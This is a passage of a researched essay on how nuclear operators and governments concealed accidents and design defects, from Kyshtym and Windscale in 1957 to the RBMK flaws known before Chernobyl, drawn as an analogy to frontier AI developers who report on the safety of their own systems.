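# Concealment of accidents and defects by nuclear operators who shared an interest in safety

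## Why nuclear operators share an interest in safety and still report on themselves

A nuclear operator is the company or state body that runs a nuclear plant and is responsible for its safety. Operators share an interest in preventing accidents, because an accident at one plant damages the business of all the others. They also supply most of the information that outsiders can use to judge how safe their plants are. Several operators, and several of the governments behind them, have hidden accidents, defects and unfavourable data, in cases from the Soviet Union and Britain in 1957 to the Hamaoka plant in Japan in 2026. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are in a partly similar position, because they also report safety findings about their own systems and a disaster at one of them would hurt the rest.

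### How a reactor works and who answers for it

A reactor makes heat by splitting atoms. When the nucleus of a uranium atom absorbs a neutron, it can split in two and release energy along with two or three new neutrons, some of which split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Engineers describe this reaction with a multiplication factor, k, the number of nuclei that split in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Reactivity, defined as (k − 1)/k, is positive when the chain reaction is growing, zero when it is steady and negative when it is dying away.

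Slightly positive reactivity is manageable because about 0.65 percent of the neutrons from uranium-235 emerge seconds late, and the reaction can't grow until they arrive. If reactivity rises above that share, the reaction can grow without the late neutrons, and power can multiply many times within a second.

Control rods absorb neutrons. Control-room staff pull them out to raise power and push them in to lower it. A scram is a rapid emergency insertion of the rods that shuts the reactor down within seconds. It stops the chain reaction, but the radioactive products of fission keep decaying and giving off heat. This heat equals 6 or 7 percent of full power just after shutdown and about half a percent a day later, which is some 15 megawatts in a large reactor. Water must therefore keep flowing past the fuel long after a scram. If the flow stops, the fuel can overheat and melt, which is called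 a meltdown.

A criticality accident is an unintended nuclear chain reaction. It can happen in a reactor that is supposed to be shut down, or outside a reactor when too much uranium collects in one vessel. A 1999 criticality accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, killed workers.

Designers put several barriers and backup systems between a fault and the outside world, an approach they call defence in depth. As a result, a cracked pipe or failed pump usually harms nobody, so people outside the plant don't notice it.

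Several parties might know about such a fault. The reactor's designer, a company or a state institute, may learn of weaknesses common to every unit of that type. Contractors carry out much of the inspection and repair. The regulator, a public authority, licenses and inspects plants and can order them to shut down. Governments write the law and sometimes own the plants, in which case the state supervises itself. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act gives utilities the primary responsibility for building and running their plants properly, as GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explained in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American regulator.

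### Why one operator's accident is every operator's problem

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling and part of the core melted. One utility ran the plant, but the NRC responded by holding utilities in general to stricter operating standards and shifting its attention from licensing new reactors to the safety of existing ones, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a think tank. Utilities complained that the new prescriptive rules distracted them from the most important safety issues.

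Public support suffered too. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a 2006 GAO report, noted that utilities had ordered no new American plant since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and that even a fairly small accident could threaten public confidence again. Orders were already declining before 1979, so the accident was not the only cause. The clearest example is the response to the meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011. Germany closed eight of its seventeen reactors within months and the rest later, though its operators had no connection with the Japanese plant. By May 2012 every reactor in Japan was idle, whichever company owned it.

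The Kemeny Commission, a presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, concluded that compliance with the NRC's rules would not by itself make plants safe enough. It urged utilities to set higher standards of their own and enforce them on one another, and in 1979 American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do so. INPO's main tool is peer review, in which staff from other operators inspect a plant and the results usually stay confidential. Around 1990 it evaluated each plant about once every 17 months, against criteria more demanding than the NRC's. INPO has no legal power over utilities, and GAO described it as working through peer pressure and the exchange of experience.

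Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the standard account of this change. Drawing on well over a hundred interviews, Rees described safety practice before the accident as appalling and credited INPO with much of the improvement. His title refers to the shared-interest argument, that each utility's future depends on how the worst of the others runs its plant. He judged this self-regulation a surprising success, and the case for it is serious. But he studied how well utilities came to run their plants, and a utility can greatly improve its operations while still withholding an awkward finding from the regulator.

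After the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986, operators drew the same lesson internationally. They founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow on 15 May 1989, and many of its programmes followed INPO's, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*. WANO gives the reasoning in its own history: "an event at one plant impacted every plant". Its members now run more than 460 reactors. WANO's sanctions are weaker than INPO's, which the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power* attributes to INPO's working within a single country's law and economy. WANO's reviewers traditionally visited each unit every four years. WANO now also collects around 60 indicators from every unit each quarter, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*.

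Even with a shared interest in safety, nuclear operators face a collective action problem. All operators benefit when one of them finds and fixes a defect, but that operator alone pays for the repair and the lost output. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sees the same kind of problem among frontier AI developers, whose collective reputation would suffer after an "AI Three Mile Island."

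### Why peer reviews stay confidential

INPO gives its plant evaluations to member utilities and to one insurer that the utilities sponsor, but not to the public. INPO officials told GAO that the evaluations list shortfalls from a standard of excellence and that publishing such a list would be counterproductive. They said staff would speak less openly to reviewers, a utility criticised in public would become defensive and aim to satisfy the rules instead of exceeding them, and INPO would end up as a second regulator. These reasons are plausible, particularly the one about candour, but they came from the organisation that wanted the secrecy, and GAO reported them without testing them.

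Under rules the NRC adopted in 1990, its resident inspectors, who work permanently at the plants, had to read every INPO evaluation of their site, but they could not take the document away, copy it or base regulatory action on it. Utilities had to report significant safety problems to the NRC separately, whatever INPO had found.

INPO's private reviews had displaced some public oversight, although GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. The NRC sent special teams to appraise management at ten plants in 1981, then cut the number to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work. The NRC also issued about 90 public notices a year to warn utilities of possible safety problems, but over two years it decided against issuing roughly a dozen others because INPO had already warned the industry in confidence. One of these,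 in 1990, concerned relief valves with wrong settings at three plants, a fault that could disable a safety system. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had already warned the industry.

A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, had meanwhile sued the NRC for INPO's reports on events at plants, which are separate from its plant evaluations. INPO gave these reports to the NRC voluntarily, on condition that the NRC keep them private. The Freedom of Information Act lets the government withhold "confidential" commercial information. Since 1974, information had counted as confidential if disclosing it would make such information harder for the government to obtain in future or would do substantial competitive harm to the supplier. Seven of eleven D.C. Circuit judges limited that test to information that people are legally required to provide, in *Critical Mass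 Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992). They held that information given voluntarily is confidential if the supplier would not customarily make it public.

The four dissenters, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg, objected that the new rule broke with precedent and ignored the nature of the information, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). They had a point, since a safety report on a nuclear plant is not an ordinary trade secret. The majority worried that suppliers who were free to stop providing information might do so.

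### What a regulator can see for itself

Because peer reviews are closed to the public, outsiders rely on the regulator, which relies heavily on the operator. The plant's staff and contractors do most of the inspecting. They test the pumps, scan the welds and record the readings. The regulator checks samples of this work because reviewing every aspect of an operator's performance would be impossible, according to an older NRC fact sheet.

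The NRC's standard programme required 2,012 hours of inspection a year at a typical two-reactor site, according to the agency's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). That is about as many hours as one full-time employee works in a year, and such a plant employs hundreds of people. In a review of the year 2010, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a group often critical of the NRC, estimated that the agency audits about 5 percent of plant activities annually.

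Much of what inspectors examine is also paperwork, which shows the hardware only as the operator has described it. In the summer of 1984 an NRC appraisal team inspected the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, concentrating on how its managers controlled the work. Nothing in the inspection pointed to the equipment failures and staff errors that later disabled the system that feeds water to the plant's steam generators. The NRC then switched to inspections that examine the equipment itself, one safety system at a time.

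In March 2026 the commissioners of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted for changes that, together with others already made or proposed, cut standard inspection hours by 38 percent. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains that inspectors will work remotely where documents and interviews suffice. The NRC staff had a reasonable case. Scrams (rapid reactor shutdowns) since 2020 have run at about half the rate of the early 2000s, and events that could have led towards an accident have fallen by about 60 percent in 25 years. Scrams are good evidence because they are hard to hide or dispute. Inspection findings of more than minor significance have also fallen, but that figure will now be harder to interpret, since fewer hours of inspection will probably produce fewer findings. In September the Senate Appropriations Committee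 (2026) published a letter questioning whether the NRC had weighed the combined effect of its many reforms on safety and independent oversight. The industry has at times wanted to go further. In 2017 it proposed replacing the NRC's engineering inspections with self-assessments, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary* (2017).

Reporting duties are supposed to cover what inspectors miss. American operators must notify the NRC of emergencies immediately and of other significant events within one, four or eight hours, according to NRC training material. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensee event report system* also requires a written report within 60 days of discovery, which the NRC makes public. Plants also submit performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. All of these are self-reports, meaning safety findings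 that outsiders learn of only because the organisation concerned chose or was obliged to disclose them. The 60 days begin when the operator discovers the event, so the duty works only if the operator notices the problem and admits noticing it.

States voluntarily rate the severity of their own nuclear events, according to *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. In Britain the sites themselves apply the ratings, and a national officer reviews them as necessary. The scale dates from 1990 and has seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below. The IAEA's leaflet *INES* places Chernobyl at level 7, the 1957 explosion at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union at 6, and both Three Mile Island and the 1957 fire at Windscale in Britain at 5. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents", which include events in which safety measures failed but nobody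 was hurt. The IAEA advises against using INES to compare countries, partly because they differ in how readily they report minor events.

### Concealment and honest ignorance

Concealment means knowingly keeping a safety-relevant fact from people entitled to it, such as a regulator or the residents near a plant. INPO keeps its evaluations confidential, but this is not in itself concealment, because NRC inspectors can read them and utilities must still report serious problems. Concealment takes five forms. To illustrate them, suppose a contractor finds a crack in a cooling pipe.

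- Silence: the operator tells nobody.
- Delay: the operator reports the crack six months later, once the plant has run through the winter.
- Falsification: the operator writes "no cracks" in the inspection record.
- Selective reporting, which means giving true results chosen so that the whole looks better than it is: the operator measures the crack by three methods and submits only the smallest figure.
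- A misleading account of causes: the operator reports the crack and blames a careless welder, though its engineers know that the same steel is cracking at other plants.

An outsider might catch a falsified record by comparing it with the pipe it describes or with an earlier copy of the record. Selective reporting includes only true statements, so a regulator can't detect it without learning what else the operator measured.

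An operator that doesn't know about a crack in a pipe isn't concealing it, even if the pipe later bursts. Nobody may have thought to inspect that section, or the instruments may have been unable to detect such a small flaw. Better instruments or a wider search might have helped in that case, but penalties for dishonesty would not. Concealment calls for other measures, such as independent checks, punishment, and protection for whistleblowers, the insiders who report wrongdoing to a regulator or the public without their organisation's consent. Cases where managers suspect a problem and put off looking are harder to classify. Whether they count as concealment depends on what the managers knew and when, which outsiders can seldom establish without the company's internal documents or testimony from someone who was there.

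## Two accidents of 1957 that governments hid: Kyshtym and Windscale

In the autumn of 1957, two serious nuclear accidents happened eleven days apart, at Mayak in the southern Urals and at Windscale on the north-west coast of England. Both sites made plutonium for nuclear weapons and belonged to the state, so no independent regulator oversaw them. The Soviet Union hid its accident altogether, while Britain announced its own within days but withheld the full report on the causes.

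### The explosion at Mayak

Extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel leaves a liquid waste so radioactive that it heats itself. Mayak's staff stored this waste in cooled underground tanks. One tank's cooling failed, and nobody repaired it. The liquid evaporated, leaving dry nitrate and acetate salts that overheated and exploded on 29 September 1957. The explosion was chemical, not nuclear, but it threw the tank's radioactive contents into the air. The accident is named after Kyshtym, a nearby town, because the closed city where Mayak's staff lived did not appear on public maps.

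Published figures for the release differ tenfold. *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth* gives about 740 petabecquerels (a petabecquerel is a million billion radioactive decays per second), while *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies* (Shishkina, Napier and colleagues, 2023) gives 74. The usual explanation is that about nine-tenths of the material fell close to the tank and the wind carried off the rest. The windborne material settled in a strip reaching about 300 km to the north-east, which scientists call the East Urals Radioactive Trace.

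*Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents* (Davies, 2017) reports that the authorities evacuated about 10,000 people. Residents of the worst-hit settlements left within 10 days, but had already received estimated external doses of 650 to 1,300 milligrays. Natural background radiation gives a person two or three milligrays a year. In settlements 35 to 55 km from the tank, evacuation took up to 250 days, and estimated doses were 50 to 270 milligrays. Officials did not tell the first evacuees why they had to leave.

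Mayak's ordinary operations had already been contaminating the region. Between 1949 and 1959 it discharged about 100 petabecquerels of liquid waste into the Techa River. Shishkina and colleagues put the number of riverside villagers exposed at more than 30,000.

### How the explosion became known

The first public account by a qualified scientist came 19 years later. Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in London, described the explosion in a few paragraphs of a *New Scientist* article about dissident scientists, *Two decades of dissidence* (1976). He wrote that hundreds of people had died, a toll that remains unconfirmed, and that many villages got the order to evacuate only when radiation sickness was apparent. He was right that a huge explosion of nuclear waste had contaminated part of the Urals. But he dated it to 1958 and blamed nuclear reactions in waste buried in shallow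 ground, and later accounts contradict him on both points.

Sir John Hill, chairman of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, dismissed the story as "a figment of the imagination", according to a review of Medvedev's later book held in CIA files. British and foreign media quoted him widely. Hill had some technical grounds for doubt, because a nuclear reaction in buried waste was an unlikely cause, and there is no sign that he was lying. But his organisation stood to lose if the public believed such accidents could happen. A shared interest in the industry's reputation can make operators slow to believe bad news about one another.

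To prove his case, Medvedev searched Soviet scientific journals and found studies of strontium-90, a long-lived product of fission, in lakes, soil and animals. The contaminated areas were far too large for any responsible scientist to have created as an experiment. The papers omitted the location, but Medvedev traced the work to the area around Mayak. Lev Tumerman, a Soviet émigré professor, supported him with an eyewitness account in the *Jerusalem Post* in December 1976. Medvedev published his evidence as *Nuclear Disaster in the Urals* in 1979, and a year later the American scientists Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach published their own analysis of the accident in *Science*.

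Files that the CIA released under the Freedom of Information Act showed that it had known of an accident at Mayak since 1959. Anna Gyorgy, an anti-nuclear writer who obtained the files, argued that the CIA had kept quiet to protect the young American nuclear industry. That motive is her inference, and an intelligence agency has other reasons not to reveal what it knows about a Soviet weapons plant. The Soviet government did not officially acknowledge the accident until 1989.

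### The fire at Windscale

Windscale's two reactors, known as piles, were large stacks of graphite with uranium fuel in horizontal channels. Fans cooled the fuel by blowing air through the channels and out of a chimney 120 metres high. Neutrons striking the graphite knocked carbon atoms out of place, and the displaced atoms stored energy, called Wigner energy after the physicist Eugene Wigner. If this energy escaped all at once, it could overheat the core. Staff therefore warmed the graphite from time to time to let the energy out gradually, a procedure called annealing.

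The ninth anneal of Pile No. 1 began on 7 October 1957. Parts of the graphite kept their energy, so staff heated the pile again. *A Significant Moment in the Development of Nuclear Liability and Compensation* (Batten, 2011) describes how the temperature rose faster than they expected, fuel caught fire, and the cooling air fed the flames. Tom Tuohy, the deputy works manager, led the firefighting. His team tried using carbon dioxide and pushing the burning fuel out with scaffolding poles, but both methods failed. On 11 October they turned to water, which put the fire out, although they knew it might react with the hot metal, produce hydrogen and cause an explosion.

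The fire released about 1,800 terabecquerels (1.8 petabecquerels) of iodine-131, according to *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood*. Cows that eat contaminated grass pass the iodine into their milk. It then collects in the thyroid glands of people who drink the milk, and children are most at risk. There was no official limit for iodine in milk, so Windscale's health physicists worked one out on the spot, 0.1 microcuries per litre. Milk samples from nearby Seascale contained eight times that amount.

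On 12 October, Windscale's general manager banned the sale of milk from local farms, and police and Milk Marketing Board staff woke farmers that night to warn them. Three days later he extended the ban to about 200 square miles and some 600 farms. The ban lasted until 29 October for most farms and until 23 November for some on the coast. Farmers received £50,000 for about three million litres of destroyed milk.

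Officials had explained little at first. The Windscale management held no public meetings until 16 October, and Batten found that the secrecy around the ban led local people to suspect a cover-up. *The Times* called the fire a "mishap" and reported that external radiation levels were not dangerous. Even so, the ban was prompt and effective. Richard Wakeford judged it "courageous but wise" in a 2007 editorial for the *Journal of Radiological Protection*, which Lowry reproduces in *Tom Tuohy, the man who saved Cumbria* (2017).

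### What Macmillan withheld

The Atomic Energy Authority appointed a committee of inquiry under Sir William Penney, the head of Britain's atomic weapons research. The committee interviewed 37 people in nine days and reported on 26 October. According to Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament, the opposition MP George Brown asked for a chairman less closely tied to the weapons work, and Hugh Gaitskell, the Labour leader, wanted an assurance that the government would hide only what security required. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan replied that he also cared about the worldwide reputation of British atomic scientists.

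On 8 November Macmillan promised the Commons the "fullest possible information" and published a government White Paper. It contained what he called a less technical version of Penney's report, which the committee itself had prepared. He described the fire as an accident during routine maintenance and said it had no bearing on the safety of the nuclear power stations then under construction. The MP Alfred Robens had stressed that such stations were valuable exports. Macmillan also admitted, as Hansard records, that all the real experts worked for the Authority in one way or another.

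Macmillan had diplomatic reasons to withhold the full report. Under the McMahon Act of 1946, the United States had stopped almost all nuclear collaboration with Britain. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on 4 October 1957, and Macmillan used the launch to press the Americans to share nuclear information again, according to *The Macmillan diaries* (2015). President Eisenhower agreed to ask Congress to change the law. Daxue Sun reports that Macmillan feared Penney's findings would put that vote at risk and decided to recall every copy of the report. Wakeford gives the same motive in Davies, writing that the report clearly identified the failings behind the fire and that these could have jeopardised cooperation, which resumed in 1958.

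Macmillan had a domestic motive as well as a diplomatic one. Government papers opened in January 1988 revealed that he had ordered the report rewritten after warnings that it would damage public confidence in the nuclear industry, according to Learning on Screen's *Windscale accident papers released* (1988).

In the terms defined earlier, the White Paper was selective reporting. Lowry makes the more serious charge that British officials, whom Tuohy reportedly called "a shower of bastards", let the Americans believe his staff were to blame. That would be a misleading account of causes.

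The government released the full Penney report in January 1988 under its thirty-year rule for official papers, but held back a limited number of other documents on the fire. Cecil Parkinson, the energy secretary, told MPs that the papers contained nothing new about the fire's causes or effects and that some 70 reports had already appeared (Hansard 1988). A year later Lord Hatch claimed in the House of Lords that the Macmillan papers also described an earlier release in 1957, of strontium-90, which had affected more than 800 farms and which the government had concealed (Hansard 1989). His claim is at least plausible, because Windscale's chimneys had leaked particles of oxidised fuel for years before the fire.

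### The case for secrecy

Both governments treated their plutonium works as part of a military contest. Sir Alan Cottrell, a metallurgist, later called the Windscale accident "the equivalent of a wartime battle", in a foreword quoted by Nuclear Engineering International. On that view, Macmillan had to weigh publishing one report in full against an alliance he thought vital to Britain's defence, and he secured the alliance. Some details were also genuine military secrets. The piles made polonium-210 for nuclear bomb triggers, and tritium, another bomb material.

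After the papers came out, Tam Dalyell, a Labour MP, asked whether people could be quite sure, even with hindsight, that Macmillan had been wrong. Dalyell mistakenly believed that Macmillan had kept the fire itself from the public, but MPs were questioning Macmillan about it in October 1957. Macmillan's actual decision is easier to defend than hiding the fire would have been.

National security still justifies only part of what Macmillan withheld. It was a reason to remove passages about bomb materials, as Gaitskell's request would have allowed, but not those about management failings. By withholding the latter, Macmillan kept information from an ally he was asking to share nuclear secrets with the Authority. The Americans had good reason to want to know how well the Authority ran its plants. Nobody can say whether Congress would have refused to share the secrets if it had read the report.

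Soviet leaders had a similar military motive and far more power to act on it. They could move thousands of people without giving a reason. The British authorities could not have secretly poured away milk from 600 farms, because they needed the help of the farmers, the police and the Milk Marketing Board. They therefore had to disclose the accident to protect the public, but they were under no comparable pressure to disclose its causes. The full Penney report became public only about a year before the Soviet Union acknowledged Kyshtym.

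### What other plants and scientists did not learn

Every country that made plutonium had to store hot liquid waste. The explosion at Mayak showed that a waste tank could blow up if its cooling failed and its contents dried out. The Soviet Union kept the details from operators elsewhere for three decades, so they had to judge the safety of their own tanks without the most important evidence. Nobody has shown that this secrecy led to a later accident.

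The concealment at Windscale withheld less safety information, because the White Paper explained Wigner energy and annealing, but the cause of the fire remained in dispute. Penney's committee cautiously concluded that Wigner energy had set a fuel element alight. Some senior staff at the Authority instead suspected one of the magnesium-lithium cartridges that the pile held to make tritium. Workers removed badly damaged cartridges of this kind from Pile No. 2 in 1958, which supported the staff's view. Wakeford had the impression that the Authority preferred to treat Penney's explanation as final. If a cartridge did start the fire, the published cause was wrong, and other reactors with such cartridges needed different precautions.

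Secrecy also distorted estimates of the harm. Three scientific papers of 1958 and 1959 mentioned that polonium had escaped but did not say how much, and the official report of 1960 on the fire's environmental effects left it out. In the early 1980s Arthur Chamberlain, a government scientist, calculated the amount, but his report drew on secret material and was secret until 1983. Two scientists at the National Radiological Protection Board, the public body that advised on radiation risks, did not know of his work and omitted polonium from their first assessment of the fire. They added it only after an outsider, John Urquhart, pointed out the omission.

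Roger Clarke later estimated that the fire caused about 100 fatal cancers, 70 of them from polonium. Such figures come from models, not patient counts. *Airborne Radioiodine* reports that studies up to 2020 found no statistically significant rise in thyroid cancer among the people most exposed to the iodine.

A minister told Parliament in 1983 that the polonium release had been public knowledge since 1958 (Hansard, 1983). He was right, and Wakeford also points to an unclassified Authority report of 1959 that identified polonium on air filters, and to a second report, written in 1961, that the Authority declassified in 1962. Both reports are evidence against a deliberate cover-up. More probably, the scientists assessing the danger were not told about the polonium because the weapons programme habitually shared information only with people who "needed to know". The Soviet ministry that ran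 Mayak, and later developed the reactors used at Chernobyl, had the same habit.

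## The reactor defects known before Chernobyl

The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran Mayak and made the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons, also developed the RBMK, a graphite-moderated, water-cooled power reactor. On 26 April 1986 an RBMK exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, largely because of two design defects. The designers had evidence of both beforehand, and engineers had measured one of them on the reactor that exploded.

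The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) gives the most detailed account of who knew about which reactor defects. It is known as INSAG-7, after the advisory group that wrote it, and corrects the group's 1986 report, which relied on a Soviet account that blamed the plant's staff. INSAG-7 reprints a 1991 report by a commission that Nikolai Shteynberg led for the Soviet regulator.

### More steam, more power

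An RBMK core is a stack of graphite 7 metres high and almost 12 metres across. About 1,660 vertical channels containing uranium fuel run through it, and water flows up the channels and partly boils. The graphite slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium. The water carries away heat and absorbs some of the neutrons.

In most Western reactors, water both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons, so losing the water stops the chain reaction. In an RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons, and it stays in place when the water is lost. Steam absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so when more of the water boils, more neutrons are left to split uranium and the power rises, which boils more water.

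The void coefficient is the change in reactivity for each percentage point increase in the share of steam bubbles, or voids, in the cooling water. It was negative in an RBMK with fresh fuel but positive, at 2.0 to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, in steady operation with partly used fuel. If all the water turned to steam, reactivity would rise by four or five times β, the fraction of neutrons that are delayed. Power can run away when reactivity exceeds β.

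The designers had calculated that reactivity would rise at first but fall below zero as the channels emptied, and that the reactor would shut itself down. Muellner (2019), in *Three Decades after Chernobyl*, notes that the regulator accepted this calculation, which proved wrong.

Measurements had shown since the 1970s that the RBMK's void coefficient could become positive. A new core contained about 240 extra absorbers, which staff removed as the fuel aged. Removing them got more energy out of the fuel but raised the void coefficient. At Leningrad unit 1, the first RBMK, engineers measured a void effect of −0.22β with 211 absorbers in place and +5.1β with 32. Chernobyl's unit 4 had one left in April 1986. In 1976 the designers chose slightly more enriched fuel and an automatic system to even out the power, but the void effect rose back towards +5β as the new fuel aged.

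All these measurements came from reactors running above half power, but the accident began at 200 megawatts of heat, about 6 percent of full power. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, explained in Nuclear Engineering International that a small rise in power produces a much larger volume of steam at that level than at full power. He was in the control room that night, went to prison for the accident and wrote the article to clear the staff's name, but INSAG-7 supports him on this point.

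### An emergency shutdown that could raise the power

Most of the control rods entered the core from above, through channels filled with water. Water absorbs neutrons, so to keep it from filling the space left by a withdrawn rod, the designers hung a length of graphite, called a displacer, below the absorbing part of the rod. When the rod was fully withdrawn, the displacer sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below.

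A scram sent the rods down. Their absorbers entered the top of the core and reduced reactivity there, but their graphite displacers pushed water out of the bottom, which increased reactivity there because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second, so clearing the water took about three seconds and full insertion took 18. In other types of reactor, full insertion takes two to four seconds, according to the Chernobyl plant's own account, *Reasons and scale of the accident*.

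A scram could raise or lower the power at first, depending on how many rods started from the very top and which part of the core was most active. An RBMK core is so large that its upper and lower halves can behave almost like separate reactors. If most rods were fully out, the scram could set off a surge in the lower half, whose heat would make steam and add still more reactivity. The IAEA's advisers thought this "positive scram" was the most likely final step in the destruction of unit 4, though they accepted that this might never be known for certain.

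The designers first planned a safer arrangement. Their 1965 draft had 68 emergency rods and absorbers 7 metres long, the full height of the core. The reactors they built had only 21 or 24 emergency rods, and most of their absorbers were 5 metres long.

### The 15-rod limit

The danger of a scram depended on how many rods were still in the core, because a rod that was already far enough in had no water left beneath its displacer and began to reduce reactivity as soon as it moved. Engineers expressed the number of rods in the core as the operating reactivity margin, an equivalent number of standard rods that allowed for those only partly inserted.

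Calculations made after the accident show that the effect of a scram depended heavily on the reactivity margin. A scram reduced reactivity strongly with a margin of about 30 rods, but with 15 rods it removed less than one β in the first six seconds, and with 7 it added reactivity for the first eight seconds. Unit 4's margin was about 8 rods shortly before the staff pressed the scram button.

The operating rules required the chief engineer's permission to run with fewer than 26 rods, and at 15 the staff had to shut the reactor down immediately. But the rules treated the margin as a way of keeping the power even across a very large core, and Dyatlov wrote that staff at Chernobyl and the other RBMK plants understood it that way. The more important reason for the limit was that a low margin left less stopping power. This was hard to guess, because withdrawn rods look like a reserve for emergencies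 and inserted rods look already used, so a low margin seemed to leave more.

The computer that calculated the operating reactivity margin stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. A low margin set off no alarm and no automatic shutdown. Muellner infers that the designers had not grasped the margin's importance, since they would otherwise have displayed it prominently and linked it to the shutdown system. The minimum permitted margin was also too low, and after the accident the authorities doubled it to the equivalent of 30 control rods.

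The Chernobyl staff still broke a rule they knew. The IAEA's advisers called some of the staff's actions "most ill judged" and pointed out that pulling out nearly all the control rods would have weakened the emergency shutdown even if the rods had been well designed.

### Leningrad, 1975

The 15-rod limit came from an accident at Leningrad unit 1 on 30 November 1975. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) reconstructs the accident largely from the memoirs of people who worked at the plant. In the early hours, staff were taking one of the unit's two turbines out of service when an engineer disconnected the wrong one, and the reactor shut down automatically.

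After a shutdown, xenon builds up in the fuel and absorbs neutrons, which can make it almost impossible to return to full power for a day or two. The shift decided to restart at once, which meant withdrawing nearly every control rod. The chain reaction resumed in only one small part of the core, which heated up so fast that the fuel's metal casings failed and a channel burst. The reactor engineer then made an emergency shutdown. The plant later removed about a hundred fuel assemblies. Nobody warned the nearby town about the release, which is estimated at between 137,000 and 1.5 million curies (about 5 to 55 petabecquerels).

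The Leningrad plant belonged to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which investigated the accident internally. The Ministry of Energy, which was preparing to run the same type of reactor at Kursk and Chernobyl, could neither join the investigation nor read the findings. Vitaly Borets, a Chernobyl engineer training at Leningrad, went to the control room the day after the accident but could not see the shift log, because the plant's director had forbidden staff to share such information with people from the Ministry of Energy.

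The official cause was a manufacturing defect in the channel that burst. Shteynberg's commission found this unconvincing because of the response that followed. In May 1976 the Ministry of Medium Machine Building set up a commission on RBMK safety, whose members asked for urgent work on whether the emergency shutdown could cope with a sudden increase in steam. The Kurchatov Institute, the RBMK's scientific manager, wanted an additional, faster shutdown system to counter the void effect. A manufacturing defect in one channel would not have called for any of this. The official explanation was therefore probably misleading, and it kept other plants from learning what they most needed to know, that the design itself was dangerous.

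The staff were also partly responsible. Vitaly Abakumov, an engineer on the shift, believed that the staff could have prevented the accident by following the operating rules, and that they broke the rules to avoid losing their bonuses. A witness whom Yusov and colleagues could not identify claimed that the investigators never learned many important details of how the reactor had been running. If so, people at the plant were hiding their own faults from the ministry, which was keeping the design's faults from other plants.

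Because of the accident, RBMKs got more control rods, automatic systems to control the power in each part of the core, and the 15-rod limit. Other plants received the limit without the experience that explained it. The faster shutdown system came only after Chernobyl. On 1 December 1975, the day after the accident, the Soviet government approved the design of Chernobyl's second pair of reactors, which included unit 4.

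### Chernobyl unit 1 and the KGB files

On 9 September 1982, fuel failed in Chernobyl's unit 1. The authorities classified the information, according to the Wilson Center, which has published a KGB report from the following day. Kyiv Post's *SBU releases part of classified documents about Chornobyl disaster* (2021) reported that Ukraine's security service later described a significant release of radioactive material. KGB officers noted that they had taken measures "to prevent panic and provocative rumors".

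The IAEA's advisers saw the 1982 accident at Chernobyl and the one at Leningrad as signs of major weaknesses in RBMKs, and found that they had led to very limited changes at most. The advisers did not establish what other plants learned about the 1982 accident. The evidence that information was kept from other plants is therefore much stronger for Leningrad, since the evidence for Chernobyl mainly concerns secrecy toward the public.

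Yusov and colleagues write that, as a rule, only a small circle of officials and the plant's staff knew about an accident. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU Archive declassified details of construction and Chernobyl disaster* describes 229 KGB documents from the early 1970s to November 1986, which show that the authorities hid accidents at Chernobyl before the explosion. Rappler's *Unsealed Soviet archives reveal cover-ups at Chernobyl plant before disaster* (2021) reports further emergencies at the plant in 1984.

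The files also show that eight years before the explosion, KGB informants among the builders reported work so poor that it could destroy the structures and cause radioactive contamination, as Bird In Flight (2016) describes. In 1983 Moscow's leaders received information that Chernobyl was one of the most dangerous nuclear plants, according to Republic World's *Soviet archives reveal cover-ups at the Chornobyl plant before the nuclear disaster* (2021). These documents are good evidence that the state knew the plant had problems and kept accidents there secret. But the builders' warning was about construction work, not steam or control rods.

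A letter sent in February 1984 makes it harder to defend the view, which many people hold in some version, that Soviet disinformation caused the Chernobyl disaster. Ukraine's foreign ministry took this view in 2021, when Ukraine released more of the files, and blamed the disaster on Soviet "state-sponsored disinformation".

### The letter of February 1984

In November and December 1983, engineers were starting up two new RBMKs, Ignalina unit 1 in Lithuania and Chernobyl unit 4. While calibrating the control rods, they found that reactivity rose when a rod began to move down from its highest position. The start-up commissions proposed remedies.

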